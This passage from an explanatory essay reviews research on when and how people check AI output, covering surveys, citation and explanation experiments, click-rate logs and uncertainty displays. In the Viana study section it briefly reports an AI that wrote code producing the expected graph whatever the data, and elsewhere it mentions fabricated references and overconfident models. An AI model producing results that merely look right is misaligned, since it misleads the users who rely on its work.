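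The survey asked about critical thinking, which includes checks such as comparing facts with other sources and running code, but also setting a goal, rewording a prompt and adjusting the tone of a draft. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the output. They then said whether six kinds of thinking took more or less effort with AI. Separate questions measured how much they trusted AI in general and their tendency to reflect on their work.

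Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. Lee and colleagues fitted a regression to see which factors were associated with it. The last column gives the number by which the odds of critical thinking are multiplied for each extra point of confidence, or for each standard-deviation increase in the tendency to reflect.

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
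| Confidence in the AI on this task | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in doing the task without AI | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| Confidence in evaluating the output | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Tendency to reflect on work | 0.52 | 1.68 |

If a worker has a 60% probability of thinking critically about a task, one more point of confidence in the AI is associated with a drop to about 43%, and one more point of confidence in doing the task alone with a rise to about 66%. The evidence for the two kinds of self-confidence is weaker than for confidence in the AI, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.046, not far below the usual cut-off of 0.05. General trust in AI made no detectable difference after accounting for confidence in the AI on the particular task.

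The cost-benefit rule would predict this pattern. Someone who thinks the AI is good at a task will consider an error unlikely, and someone who feels able to evaluate the output will expect a check to be quick and to catch any errors.

But this survey relies on people's own accounts and cannot show cause, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A worker who checked an answer and found a mistake may have lowered their rating of the AI afterwards. Easy tasks could both raise confidence in the AI and require little thought. The researchers also began by explaining critical thinking with examples such as verifying code, which helped participants recognise it but may also have prompted them to report it. Participants who were confident in their own abilities were also not necessarily skilled.

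### Stated motives and obstacles

Participants also explained in their own words why they did or did not think critically. The table below shows how many people gave each reason and, in the last column, which part of the rule it corresponds to.

| Reason | People (of 319) | Part of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **For critical thinking** | | |
| Avoiding bad outcomes | 116 | Loss |
| Improving the work | 74 | Loss |
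| Learning a skill | 13 | None |
| **Against critical thinking** | | |
| Trust in the AI or reliance on it | 83 | Chance of error |
| Difficulty improving the answer | 72 | Cost of repair |
| Difficulty inspecting the answer | 58 | Detection rate |
| Trivial task | 55 | Loss |
| Lack of time | 44 | Cost |
| AI output only secondary to the goal | 14 | Loss |
| Someone else's job | 11 | Loss |

A pharmacist double-checked training records written with ChatGPT because a mistake could have led to suspension. People writing social media posts or summarising meeting minutes thought they had less to lose from a mistake.

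The rule leaves out learning, because it treats a check that finds nothing as wasted effort. One participant who asked ChatGPT to fix code made sure to understand the solution so they could manage alone next time. That effort would be useful even if the code was right, and it would probably make later checks faster and more successful. The simple version of the rule also leaves out the difficulty of improving the answer, because it treats an error as harmless once someone finds it. If correcting a wrong figure takes £100 of work, finding it saves £400 instead of £500. The check that was worth £6 is then worth £4.80, which is less than the £5 it costs.

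### Suspicion and past experience

The chance of error is the hardest part of the rule to know, so people guess it from how an answer looks and how well the tool has worked before. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Of the 187 who used tools like ChatGPT, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% selectively and 11% never.

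A quarter of the participants said that whether they check an answer depends on the consequences of a mistake. They were more likely to check an answer for a university essay or for work than one about general knowledge. Others mentioned their knowledge of the subject, their past experience or a gut feeling that an answer was strange. One participant combined several of these factors and was more likely to check when an error would do more harm, when their own knowledge helped them less in judging the answer, and when the answer seemed less logical.

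The 38% is probably too high. Some participants who said they always verify also admitted to accepting AI-written summaries uncritically. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter of the participants were students.

A larger survey, by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, produced a much lower figure. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey, which covered a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. Respondents were asked an open question about whether, why and how they check results, and 890 gave usable answers. Three-quarters said they check at least sometimes, but only 13% wrote that they always do. Another 28% just said yes, and some of them might have picked "always" if they had been given a list of options.

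In the same survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this fails when an answer contains only errors that are hard to spot. Suppose 10 of the analyst's 100 figures are wrong and 4 of those look odd. If the analyst checks every odd-looking figure and has a 60% chance of catching each error checked, they will catch 2.4 errors on average. Even a perfect check would catch only 4, because the other 6 don't look odd and so wouldn't be checked.

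Suspicion still strongly prompts people to check answers. In an experiment reported in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found that doubts about an answer's accuracy made people more likely to verify it, but cues to verify did not.

Experience with an AI tool can make people check its answers more or less often. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents always check because an assistant once gave them references that did not exist. Others checked at first and stopped as their trust grew. In the study by Ryser and colleagues, 68% of participants had come across a hallucination. When asked how such experiences affected their trust, 31% described a significant loss and 49% said it had not changed.

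People may also think an error is less likely because they believe someone or something else has already checked the answer. Fahn and Li argue that people who believe a system has checked the work see less benefit in checking it carefully themselves. An analyst who knows that the assistant searches the web before answering might reason the same way.

### Knowledge of the subject

Someone who knows the heat pump market can see that a figure is implausible, knows which report to open and will recognise the right table in it. So people who know a subject can better judge how likely an answer is to be wrong, and when they check it, they catch more errors with less effort.

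Knowing a subject well can also make a check seem unnecessary. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents looks answers up unless they know the subject well enough to judge them unaided. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people who were more confident in their own ability reported more critical thinking. These findings may be compatible, because Lee and colleagues counted judging an answer from one's own knowledge as critical thinking, while the respondent was talking about searching elsewhere. An expert might judge more answers from knowledge and look fewer up.

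People who know little about a subject most need outside checks and find them hardest to make. A participant in Lee and colleagues' survey said it is hard to tell whether the AI is right about an unfamiliar topic. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) reports the same problem at hackathons, where teams build software in a short time. Participants could not reliably judge AI output in fields they did not fully understand. *Verified, not generated* (2026) uses the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort students need to tell usable AI output from unusable. This burden is heaviest for weaker students, who know less about the subject.

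*The verification divide*, a paper by researchers at Yale and Nanjing accepted at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a mathematical model in which a person decides how much of a task to delegate and how much effort to spend on checking. In the model, tiny differences in the ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. The simple rule has a similar threshold. Suppose an answer has a 2% chance of error, an error would lose £500 and a check costs £5. A check is then worth £5.10 to an analyst who detects 51% of errors and £4.90 to one who detects 49%, so the first would check everything and the second nothing. In practice nobody knows their own detection rate that precisely, so the split would be less sharp.

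People who rely on AI can lose the knowledge they need to check its answers. One doctoral student interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) had given ChatGPT so much of their statistical programming that they forgot how to set up a basic data table. They later found that a graph stayed the same whatever data they put in. The AI had written a function that generated the expected result, and the student had accepted the code without noticing.

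### Who bears the loss

The result of the rule depends on whose loss it counts. Suppose a wrong figure costs the company £500 but leads only to an awkward conversation for the analyst, who would pay £100 to avoid it. The check is then worth £6 to the company and £1.20 to the analyst, so it is rational for the analyst to skip it even though that is expensive for the employer. *AI Debt* argues that the person who leaves AI output unchecked is often not the one who bears the burden later. A marketing writer in Lee and colleagues' survey left checking to another part of the team.

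When the person who can check an answer is also accountable for it, they bear more of the loss if it is wrong. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one practitioner described reading AI output line by line because they were accountable for it, and said AI had not lightened their mental load. The chance of being caught matters too. A commentary in Information Matters suggests that people who skip checks may assume they are unlikely to get a false result, or unlikely to get caught using one.

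### The verification burden

Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) defines it similarly, as the workload, time and mental intensity of managing verification. Feigh adds that checking also reduces motivation, because writing a report produces visible progress, while an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong. A worker whose AI tool usually performs well may therefore gradually become less vigilant.

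The length of an answer is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check. In *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while an expert can quickly assess a long summary of familiar material. The heat pump figure fits on one line, but finding out how the industry report arrived at it could take an afternoon.

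Estimates of the total burden of checking usually include other work. Glean's average of 6.4 hours a week, reported by People Matters, covers supplying context as well as reviewing. But in Lee and colleagues' study, participants said that evaluating and quality-checking took less effort with AI than without it in 55% of the examples where the question applied, and more effort in 16%. Lee and colleagues note that some participants confused an easier task with easier critical thinking. Others may have evaluated less. Still, 56 people described extra work in verifying information, including a lawyer who had to check whether the laws ChatGPT cited were real.

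Viana and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students who also worked as researchers at a US university, 35 of whom used AI assistants. The interviewers describe a cycle in which a failure alerts users to a risk, they find a way to limit it, and they then find a reason to accept the remaining risk. Thirty-one students described checking answers outside the AI, and 12 compared answers from different models. To justify the remaining risk, 33 said they used AI only for suitable tasks, such as tedious work where a mistake would matter little, and 29 said it saved them time.

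Some people in the interviews also made a choice that the rule leaves out, which is to stop using AI for a task. Twenty-two participants had dropped it for particular tasks while still using it for others. One stopped using it to find research papers because sorting the real ones from the invented ones took at least as long as searching without it. Viana and colleagues conclude that AI saves time only when prompting, verifying and repairing together take less time than the old way of working. Suppose the analyst needs two minutes to ask for a figure, ten to check it and, on average, one for repairs. If finding the figure in the industry report takes eleven minutes, it makes sense to skip the assistant, which takes thirteen. A calculation that starts after the answer has appeared would not show this, because it leaves out the time spent asking.

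These students all came from one university and volunteered for an hour-long interview about AI, so the counts don't show how common each habit is among office workers.

### Knowing when to stop

A person writing a report usually knows when it is good enough to send. As Feigh explains, a person checking an answer has no signal that they have checked enough, because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. If they find nothing, either the answer is right or they missed an error.

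In theory, the analyst can use the rule to decide when to stop checking. Of 1,000 figures with a 2% chance of error, 20 are wrong. A check that detects 60% of errors catches 12 and leaves 8 among the 988 figures that passed. Each of those now has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, so a second check would cost £5 but be worth only about £2.40, and the analyst should stop.

This assumes that the second check is as good at finding the remaining errors as the first was at finding the original ones. An analyst who rereads the same table will probably miss whatever they missed the first time, while a colleague who covers the sector might see it at once. The analyst also needs to know the chance of error and the detection rate, but usually doesn't know either.

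Longer answers are harder still. If a market summary makes twelve separate claims, each with a 2% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 22%. If the analyst checks six and finds no errors, there is still an 11% chance of at least one in the other six. If the analyst does find an error, they have to correct it, check the correction and consider whether the same fault affects the other claims. According to research that Feigh cites, people are less likely to fix a known mistake when fixing it takes more work.

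Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that nobody can verify everything, and propose checking at "decision gates". Researchers can leave an AI's idea unverified while they are exploring, as long as everyone can see that it is provisional. Before the next important step, they check the claims that step depends on, or an accountable person explicitly accepts the risk. The analyst could leave the €4.2 billion figure unchecked in rough notes but would have to verify it before putting it in a forecast. The advantage is that the analyst would choose which claims to check by their importance rather than by whether they look odd. Celik and Al-Hashimi argue for this method but do not test it.

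### Do people follow the rule?

The reasons people give mostly fit the rule. They say they check more when a mistake would matter and when they doubt the answer, and less when a check would take too long. Feigh also cites research in which people decided when to check AI output by weighing the downsides of checking against the benefits. But people need reasonable estimates to follow the rule well, and their estimates are often poor.

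Most people know that AI makes mistakes. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 70% said it does so at least sometimes and 2% said never. But "sometimes" could mean one answer in three or one in a thousand, and the rule leads to opposite decisions in those two cases. Ryser and colleagues describe earlier research in which fluent, confident text led users to overestimate how reliable AI was. In their own study, 14% of participants were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, and some seem to have first learned of the problem from the example in the questionnaire. Feigh mentions a finding that people tend to see an AI agent as either capable or incapable, and someone who thinks that way would not notice if the error rate fell from 2% to 1%.

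People also confuse two parts of the rule, how much an error would matter and how likely it is. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' study said they trust the information 100% when it is fine to be wrong, but only 70–80% when it has to be correct. Higher stakes make an error more harmful, but they don't make the same answer less likely to be true. The participant may still check the right answers, because they trust high-stakes answers less. But someone who feels certain about every low-stakes answer has no reason to notice when one turns out to matter.

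The time a check takes is also hard to judge. Feigh describes a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Workers who misjudge the time for a whole task by that much are unlikely to know how long a single check takes.

Experience corrects these estimates only slowly. In the original example, 2% of figures are wrong and a check finds 60% of those, so about 12 checks in 1,000 turn up an error. An analyst who makes 50 checks has a 55% chance of finding nothing. With the better assistant, that rises to 74%, so a careful analyst would probably find no errors in 50 checks and, as far as they could see, have good reason to stop checking.

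An employer could do better by pooling records. If a team logs every check and finds 12 errors in 1,000 checks, it can multiply 1.2% by the £500 loss to estimate that a check is worth £6, without knowing the error rate or the detection rate separately. It has to divide the errors found by the number of answers checked. If it checked a random 500 of 1,000 answers, it would find about 6 errors, and dividing by all 1,000 would give only £3 per check.

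To test whether people follow the rule, researchers would need to vary its parts and watch what people do. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Participants would work on a literature review using AI output that includes invented citations and misleading conclusions, and system logs would record whether they verify it. The experiment would compare people with different levels of ability to verify and different amounts of time pressure, to find out when scepticism leads to a check.

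## Citations, source links and explanations

A check is worth making more often when it costs less, and the usual way to lower the cost is to put a link to a source beside the claim. Suppose the analyst's assistant links the €4.2 billion figure to the right page of the industry report, cutting the time for a check from ten minutes to two and the cost from £5 to £1. If the check still finds 60% of errors and an error still costs £500, checking is now worthwhile when more than one figure in 300 is wrong, instead of one in 60.

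But a link can also discourage people from checking an AI answer, because it makes the answer look as though someone has already checked it. If an analyst does open the linked report, they may see that it gives a figure of €3.9 billion, different from the one in the answer, and catch the error.

Comparing answers with and without links measures all of these effects together. To separate them, researchers have attached irrelevant citations to answers, which can reassure people without helping them check. They have also recorded who opens the links, and compared the effects of different kinds of evidence among people who all looked at it.

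### Reassurance without reading

Some people treat sources as a replacement for checking. The interviewees in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* took linked sources as an assurance that a chatbot's answer was accurate. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 77 chatbot users described what would make them more confident without double-checking, and they most often asked for sources. This is somewhat reasonable, since an assistant that looks things up may well be more accurate than one that answers from memory.

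Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how much the mere presence of citations raises trust. In March 2024, 303 people on Prolific each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five numbered marks after each answer. Hovering over a mark showed a web address. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the addresses came from other participants' questions and so were unrelated to the answer.

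Participants rated their trust in answers without citations at 7.73 on average, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), so most of the increase in trust can't have come from looking at the sources.

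The evidence that even random citations raise trust is weaker than Ding and colleagues suggest. In their regression, relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust, and random ones scored 0.27 points below relevant ones, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points above none. The first two figures each have a standard error of about 0.09, so a difference of 0.13 could easily be chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

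It is also unclear why random citations scored lower than relevant ones. Participants could tell that a citation was irrelevant only by hovering over it, and few did.

Participants who looked at the addresses tended to trust the answers less, though their doubt may have come before or after they looked. Answers with random citations that participants had looked at scored 7.55, statistically no different from answers with no citations. But seeing an irrelevant address did not lower people's trust in later answers. Ding and colleagues recorded only mouse movements, not whether anyone opened a source, and a mouse can cross a citation by accident. This may help explain why 58% of people with five citations "checked" at least one, compared with 25% of those with a single citation.

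### Links and explanations compared

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured whether people adopt wrong answers, which trust ratings don't show. Their experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, involved 308 US adults on Prolific. They registered their analysis plan before they collected the data, in August 2024.

Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each, they saw one response from "Theta", a fictional AI model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants did not know this. Half of the responses included an explanation, meaning a paragraph of supporting detail, and half included three links. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations of correctness, explanation and links once. They could open the links but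 had been asked not to search the web.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write the explanations for both right and wrong answers. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. They were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader could use them to spot a wrong answer.

| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Opened a link, right answers | Opened a link, wrong answers |
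|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | n/a | n/a |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | n/a | n/a |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.0% | 22.1% |

When the AI's answers came with no explanation or links, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

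Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Explanations also satisfied people's curiosity, whether or not they were correct. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65.3% of wrong answers that had no explanation or links, compared with 27.6% of those with an explanation and 47.1% of those with links.

Links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by about 6. The rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. When links were present, participants also spent longer on wrong answers (1.39 minutes) than on right ones (1.24), perhaps because they were trying to reconcile the answer with the source. Still, more than two-thirds of participants accepted a wrong answer that they could have refuted by clicking a link.

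Whether links should come with an explanation depends on how often the assistant is right. Theta was right half the time, and links alone led to slightly more correct final answers (52.6%) than links with an explanation (51.5%). If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, links with an explanation would lead to 77.1% correct answers, compared with 71.3% for links alone. People given explanations would also accept slightly more of the assistant's errors, 3.8 per 100 answers instead of 3.4. An employer would have to decide whether accepting more right answers is worth accepting the extra errors. In practice, people would probably reject fewer answers from a better assistant.

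### Contradictions in an explanation

An explanation can also help people find an error if it contains something they can check. GPT-4o contradicted itself in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. In one, it wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

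That is an improvement, but people agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so the contradictions did little more than cancel out the extra agreement that a consistent explanation produced. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, since the responses were short and required no special knowledge. But the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. They all came from three questions, which may have differed from the others in some other way.

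### Who opened the links

Participants opened at least one link for 318 of the 1,232 responses that included links, or 25.8%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time. Those 45 people, 15% of the sample, accounted for 57% of the responses checked this way.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) also found that the decision to fact-check a chatbot's answer depended mainly on the user. Participants who understood chatbots better did not check more often, but they gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong. This suggests that training people to understand AI could help them catch more errors without making them check more.

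Kim and colleagues' click data allow a rough estimate of both parts of the catch rate. Participants opened a link for 25% of the wrong answers that had links, and reached the right answer in 37.0% of those cases. Checking through links therefore caught at most about 9% of the wrong answers that had them. When participants didn't open a link, they still rejected 24.2% of wrong answers, compared with 19.5% when there were no links, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants also chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or better informed to begin with.

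Most people who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were good. The links made sources easier to find but did not reduce the reading, because each led to a whole web page rather than a particular sentence. To answer the question about Brazil, a person might have to find its population on one page and the continent's on another, then do the division.

An earlier study by the same researchers had a much higher click rate. Sixteen people thought aloud over video while they answered questions with ChatGPT, and they checked sources in 63.8% of the cases where it provided them. Talking to a researcher probably made them more careful. They rarely asked for sources until the researchers showed them example prompts. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), the chat system gave no sources by default, and only one participant asked for studies to support a claim. Another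 said they couldn't verify an answer but would trust it "100%".

### Passages, full documents and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence in a task closer to office work. AI tools increasingly extract details from documents into tables, and a person then has to check each entry. The researchers gave 162 US adults on Prolific 15 such entries from three articles about protecting threatened animals, covering details such as where a study took place and what it found. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had produced all the entries, about 30% of which were plausible but wrong.

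One group of 54 could open the full article. Instead of the article, a second group of the same size saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the entry, and a third saw an explanation that the same model had written.

The first three rows and the last row of the table are published averages. The detection and false alarm rates are calculated from them.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
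|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong entries detected | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right entries rejected (false alarms) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but this hides a large difference in how they handled errors. A person makes a correct judgement by accepting a right entry or rejecting a wrong one. Since 30% of the entries were wrong, the calculation is:

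*Detection rate* = (share of correct judgements − share of entries accepted + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the group with AI explanations, this gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 41%. Irons and colleagues confirmed in their own analysis that this group did significantly worse on wrong entries than either other group. Its members scored well overall because they accepted nearly every entry and most entries were right. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups.

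The passages saved more than a quarter of the time without reducing the detection rate, but they led to more false alarms. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm an entry, and some people seem to have rejected what they could not confirm. These false alarms would matter more with a more accurate AI. If 20 of 1,000 entries were wrong and the rates stayed the same, people with passages would catch about 16 errors and wrongly reject about 156 correct entries, while people with the full article would catch about 15 and wrongly reject about 89. Letting people open the article when the passages are inconclusive might avoid many of those rejections, but Irons and colleagues did not test that combination.

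The three groups were about equally accurate on entries that were short facts, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with AI explanations. They also scored higher than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance.

Irons and colleagues instructed the AI model that wrote the explanations to justify every entry, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would explain whether it thought the entry was correct. The model sometimes pointed out the error anyway. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped more, so the result applies mainly to explanations written to support an answer, as AI assistants' explanations often are.

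This study measures how well people detect errors once they look at the evidence, so it too can't show how often people check. The researchers discarded responses to an article when a participant had not opened enough of the evidence, and replaced participants who repeatedly opened too little.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations help only when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task oneself. The results from both experiments fit that argument. The contradictory explanation about Brazil contained the two numbers a reader needed to refute it. The explanations in Irons and colleagues' study came without the article, so readers could check them only for plausibility. Those explanations helped readers reach a verdict faster but didn't make it easier to find out whether the entry was right.

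### How often people click in practice

Unlike experiments, in which participants know they are meant to evaluate answers, browsing logs record what people do unprompted. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew Research Center study by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), analysed browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the page that cites sources. They clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview.

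The 1% is probably somewhat too low. It counts only clicks on the first three sources, and only if the click was the person's next step after seeing the page. The researchers also collected the search pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may have seen different sources or no AI Overview. But even if the true rate were several times higher, people would still not be using the links to check the great majority of summaries.

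*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied ChatGPT use on US household computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to an outside website, and about three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never made such a visit. The monthly share of sessions with a visit rose from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7% as OpenAI extended web search to more users.

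That figure includes many answers that had no sources, such as a draft of a birthday message. It also counts visits made for reasons other than checking, such as shopping, and misses people who searched for a claim in another tab. Google searches led to an outside visit much more often, in 31.1% of cases, but people using a search engine often have to open a page to get an answer.

The table shows how much the rate depends on the setting and on what counts as a check.

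| Setting | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google pages with an AI Overview (Chapekis and colleagues) | Clicking on a cited source next | About 1% of visits |
| ChatGPT at home (Shi and colleagues) | Visiting any outside website | 5.4% of sessions |
| Online experiment (Ding and colleagues) | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Online experiment (Kim and colleagues) | Opening a link | 25.8% of answers with links |
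| Think-aloud study (Kim and colleagues) | Checking sources | 63.8% of cases with sources |

People report much more checking than the logs show. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods. But, as in the workplace surveys, "some of the time" can include people who seldom check.

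### Do these rates apply to work?

Someone writing a report for a client has more reason to open a source than someone looking up a film's release date. Shi and colleagues' data may show such a difference. When people were mostly visiting websites for software developers around the time of a ChatGPT session, 13.6% of sessions led to an outside visit, compared with 12.9% when they were mostly visiting academic websites. These rates are probably a better guide to professional research than Google's 1%, but they come from household computers and count outside visits for any purpose.

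The closest evidence to real work comes from Asta, an AI research assistant for scientists made by the Allen Institute for AI. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed its logs from February to August 2025 in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*. One of Asta's tools writes a report in which each citation opens a card with excerpts from the cited paper. The rate of clicks on this evidence rose by 27% in relative terms between a user's first and fourth query, so a rate of 10% would become 12.7%. Haddad and colleagues take the increase as a sign that users learn they can verify claims this way.

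In Asta's other tool, which finds papers, clicks through to the papers fell by 24% over the same period. The researchers attribute this to the list of results already telling people enough. An employer who counted only visits to outside pages might conclude that staff were checking less, when some were reading the evidence inside the tool.

Checking citations takes time and effort even for people whose job is to evaluate research. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 178 of 203 peer reviewers named lack of time as an obstacle to verifying the citations in research papers, and 96 said the work took substantial mental effort. Office workers who use an AI assistant to save time have even less reason to read every source.

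### Why a real link may not support the claim

An invented source, like the fictitious cases lawyers have cited in court, is fairly easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing. But a real link opens a page, often on the right subject, so an analyst who glances at it may feel the check is complete.

The assistant may have misread the page. For example, the €4.2 billion in the industry report might be a forecast. The assistant might also have combined two sources. If the market sizes came from one report and the 11% growth rate from another that defines the market differently, each number would match its source, but the three numbers would contradict each other.

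A linked page can also be related to an answer without being its source, as in both experiments with links. Ding and colleagues searched Google for text that ChatGPT had already written and attached the top results. They called these citations valid, but their method ensured only that the pages were relevant. Kim and colleagues attached Perplexity's sources to text from ChatGPT. An assistant that similarly added links after writing its answer could cite a reputable page that never mentions the claim.

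*Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) describes a method for making citations more accurate, but warns that even a correctly cited passage can be wrong or misleading out of context. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) splits each response into small statements, checks whether the cited source supports each one, and assesses whether the source is credible. The analyst needs to make both checks, because a manufacturer's press release may contain exactly the figure in the answer and still exaggerate the market.

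How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on questions about the news and told them to cite their sources. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate, at 97.8%, but came fifth for accuracy, at 85.0%. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of answers, but came third for accuracy, at 93.7%. Across all six, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant, though six chatbots are too few to rule out a real relationship.

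The position of a link also matters. If a paragraph makes four claims and has one link at the end, the linked page may support only one of them. An analyst who opens it and finds the €4.2 billion figure has checked that claim, but could easily assume the page also confirms the growth rate.

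## Displays of uncertainty

An uncertainty display uses words, numbers or colours to show how likely an answer, or part of it, is to be wrong. Links make answers easier to check, but they don't help an analyst with 100 figures decide which ones to check. In the earlier example, 10 of the figures were wrong and only 4 of those looked odd, so an analyst who checked only the odd-looking figures would miss the other 6 errors. Ideally, an uncertainty display would lead the analyst to those 6.

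### Where the numbers come from

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and then picking a token. Software can record the probability of each token the model picked. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these probabilities into a score for each word:

*Word uncertainty* = 1 − *e*^(average log probability of the word's tokens)

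If a model writes a word in three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average of their natural logarithms is −0.34, and the word's uncertainty is 1 − e^(−0.34), or 29%.

The probability an AI model assigns to a word measures how predictable the word is, not whether the claim is true. In a sentence about the heat pump market, "worth" might have a low probability only because "valued at" would have fit just as well. A wrong figure that many websites repeat might have a high probability.

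Word probabilities are more useful when there are only a few possible answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For questions with short written answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

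Developers can ask the model how confident it is and display the percentage it gives. This is simpler than using the model's probabilities and works even when developers can't see them, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found it less accurate.

Developers can also ask the assistant the same question several times and compare the answers. If it gives €4.2 billion nine times out of ten, that figure scores better than it would if the assistant gave six different figures. But the extra answers cost money, and a model that has learned a wrong figure may repeat it every time.

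### Calibration

A display is calibrated if its numbers match how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain should be correct.

Suppose the analyst collects 50 figures about large national markets, 5 of them wrong, and 50 about small ones, 15 of them wrong. The table compares three uncertainty displays that could accompany the figures.

| Display | Confidence, large markets | Confidence, small markets | Calibrated | Shows where errors are likelier |
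|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 80% | 80% | Yes, across all 100 | No |
| C | 99% | 95% | No | Yes |

If the analyst has time to check 50 figures, displays A and C would both direct those checks to the small markets, where they would cover 15 of the 20 wrong figures. Display B gives no reason to check one figure over another, and 50 random checks would cover only 10 wrong figures on average. A display can direct checking well only if it shows more uncertainty on wrong answers than on right ones, which calibration does not guarantee.

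Calibration matters when the analyst decides how many figures to check. As in the earlier example, a check costs £5 and finds 60% of errors, and an error costs £500. Display C implies a 1% chance of error for a large market, so a check looks worth only £3. The true chance is 10%, so the check is worth £30 and the analyst would be wrong to skip it. Language models are often overconfident in this way, even when their answers are wrong.

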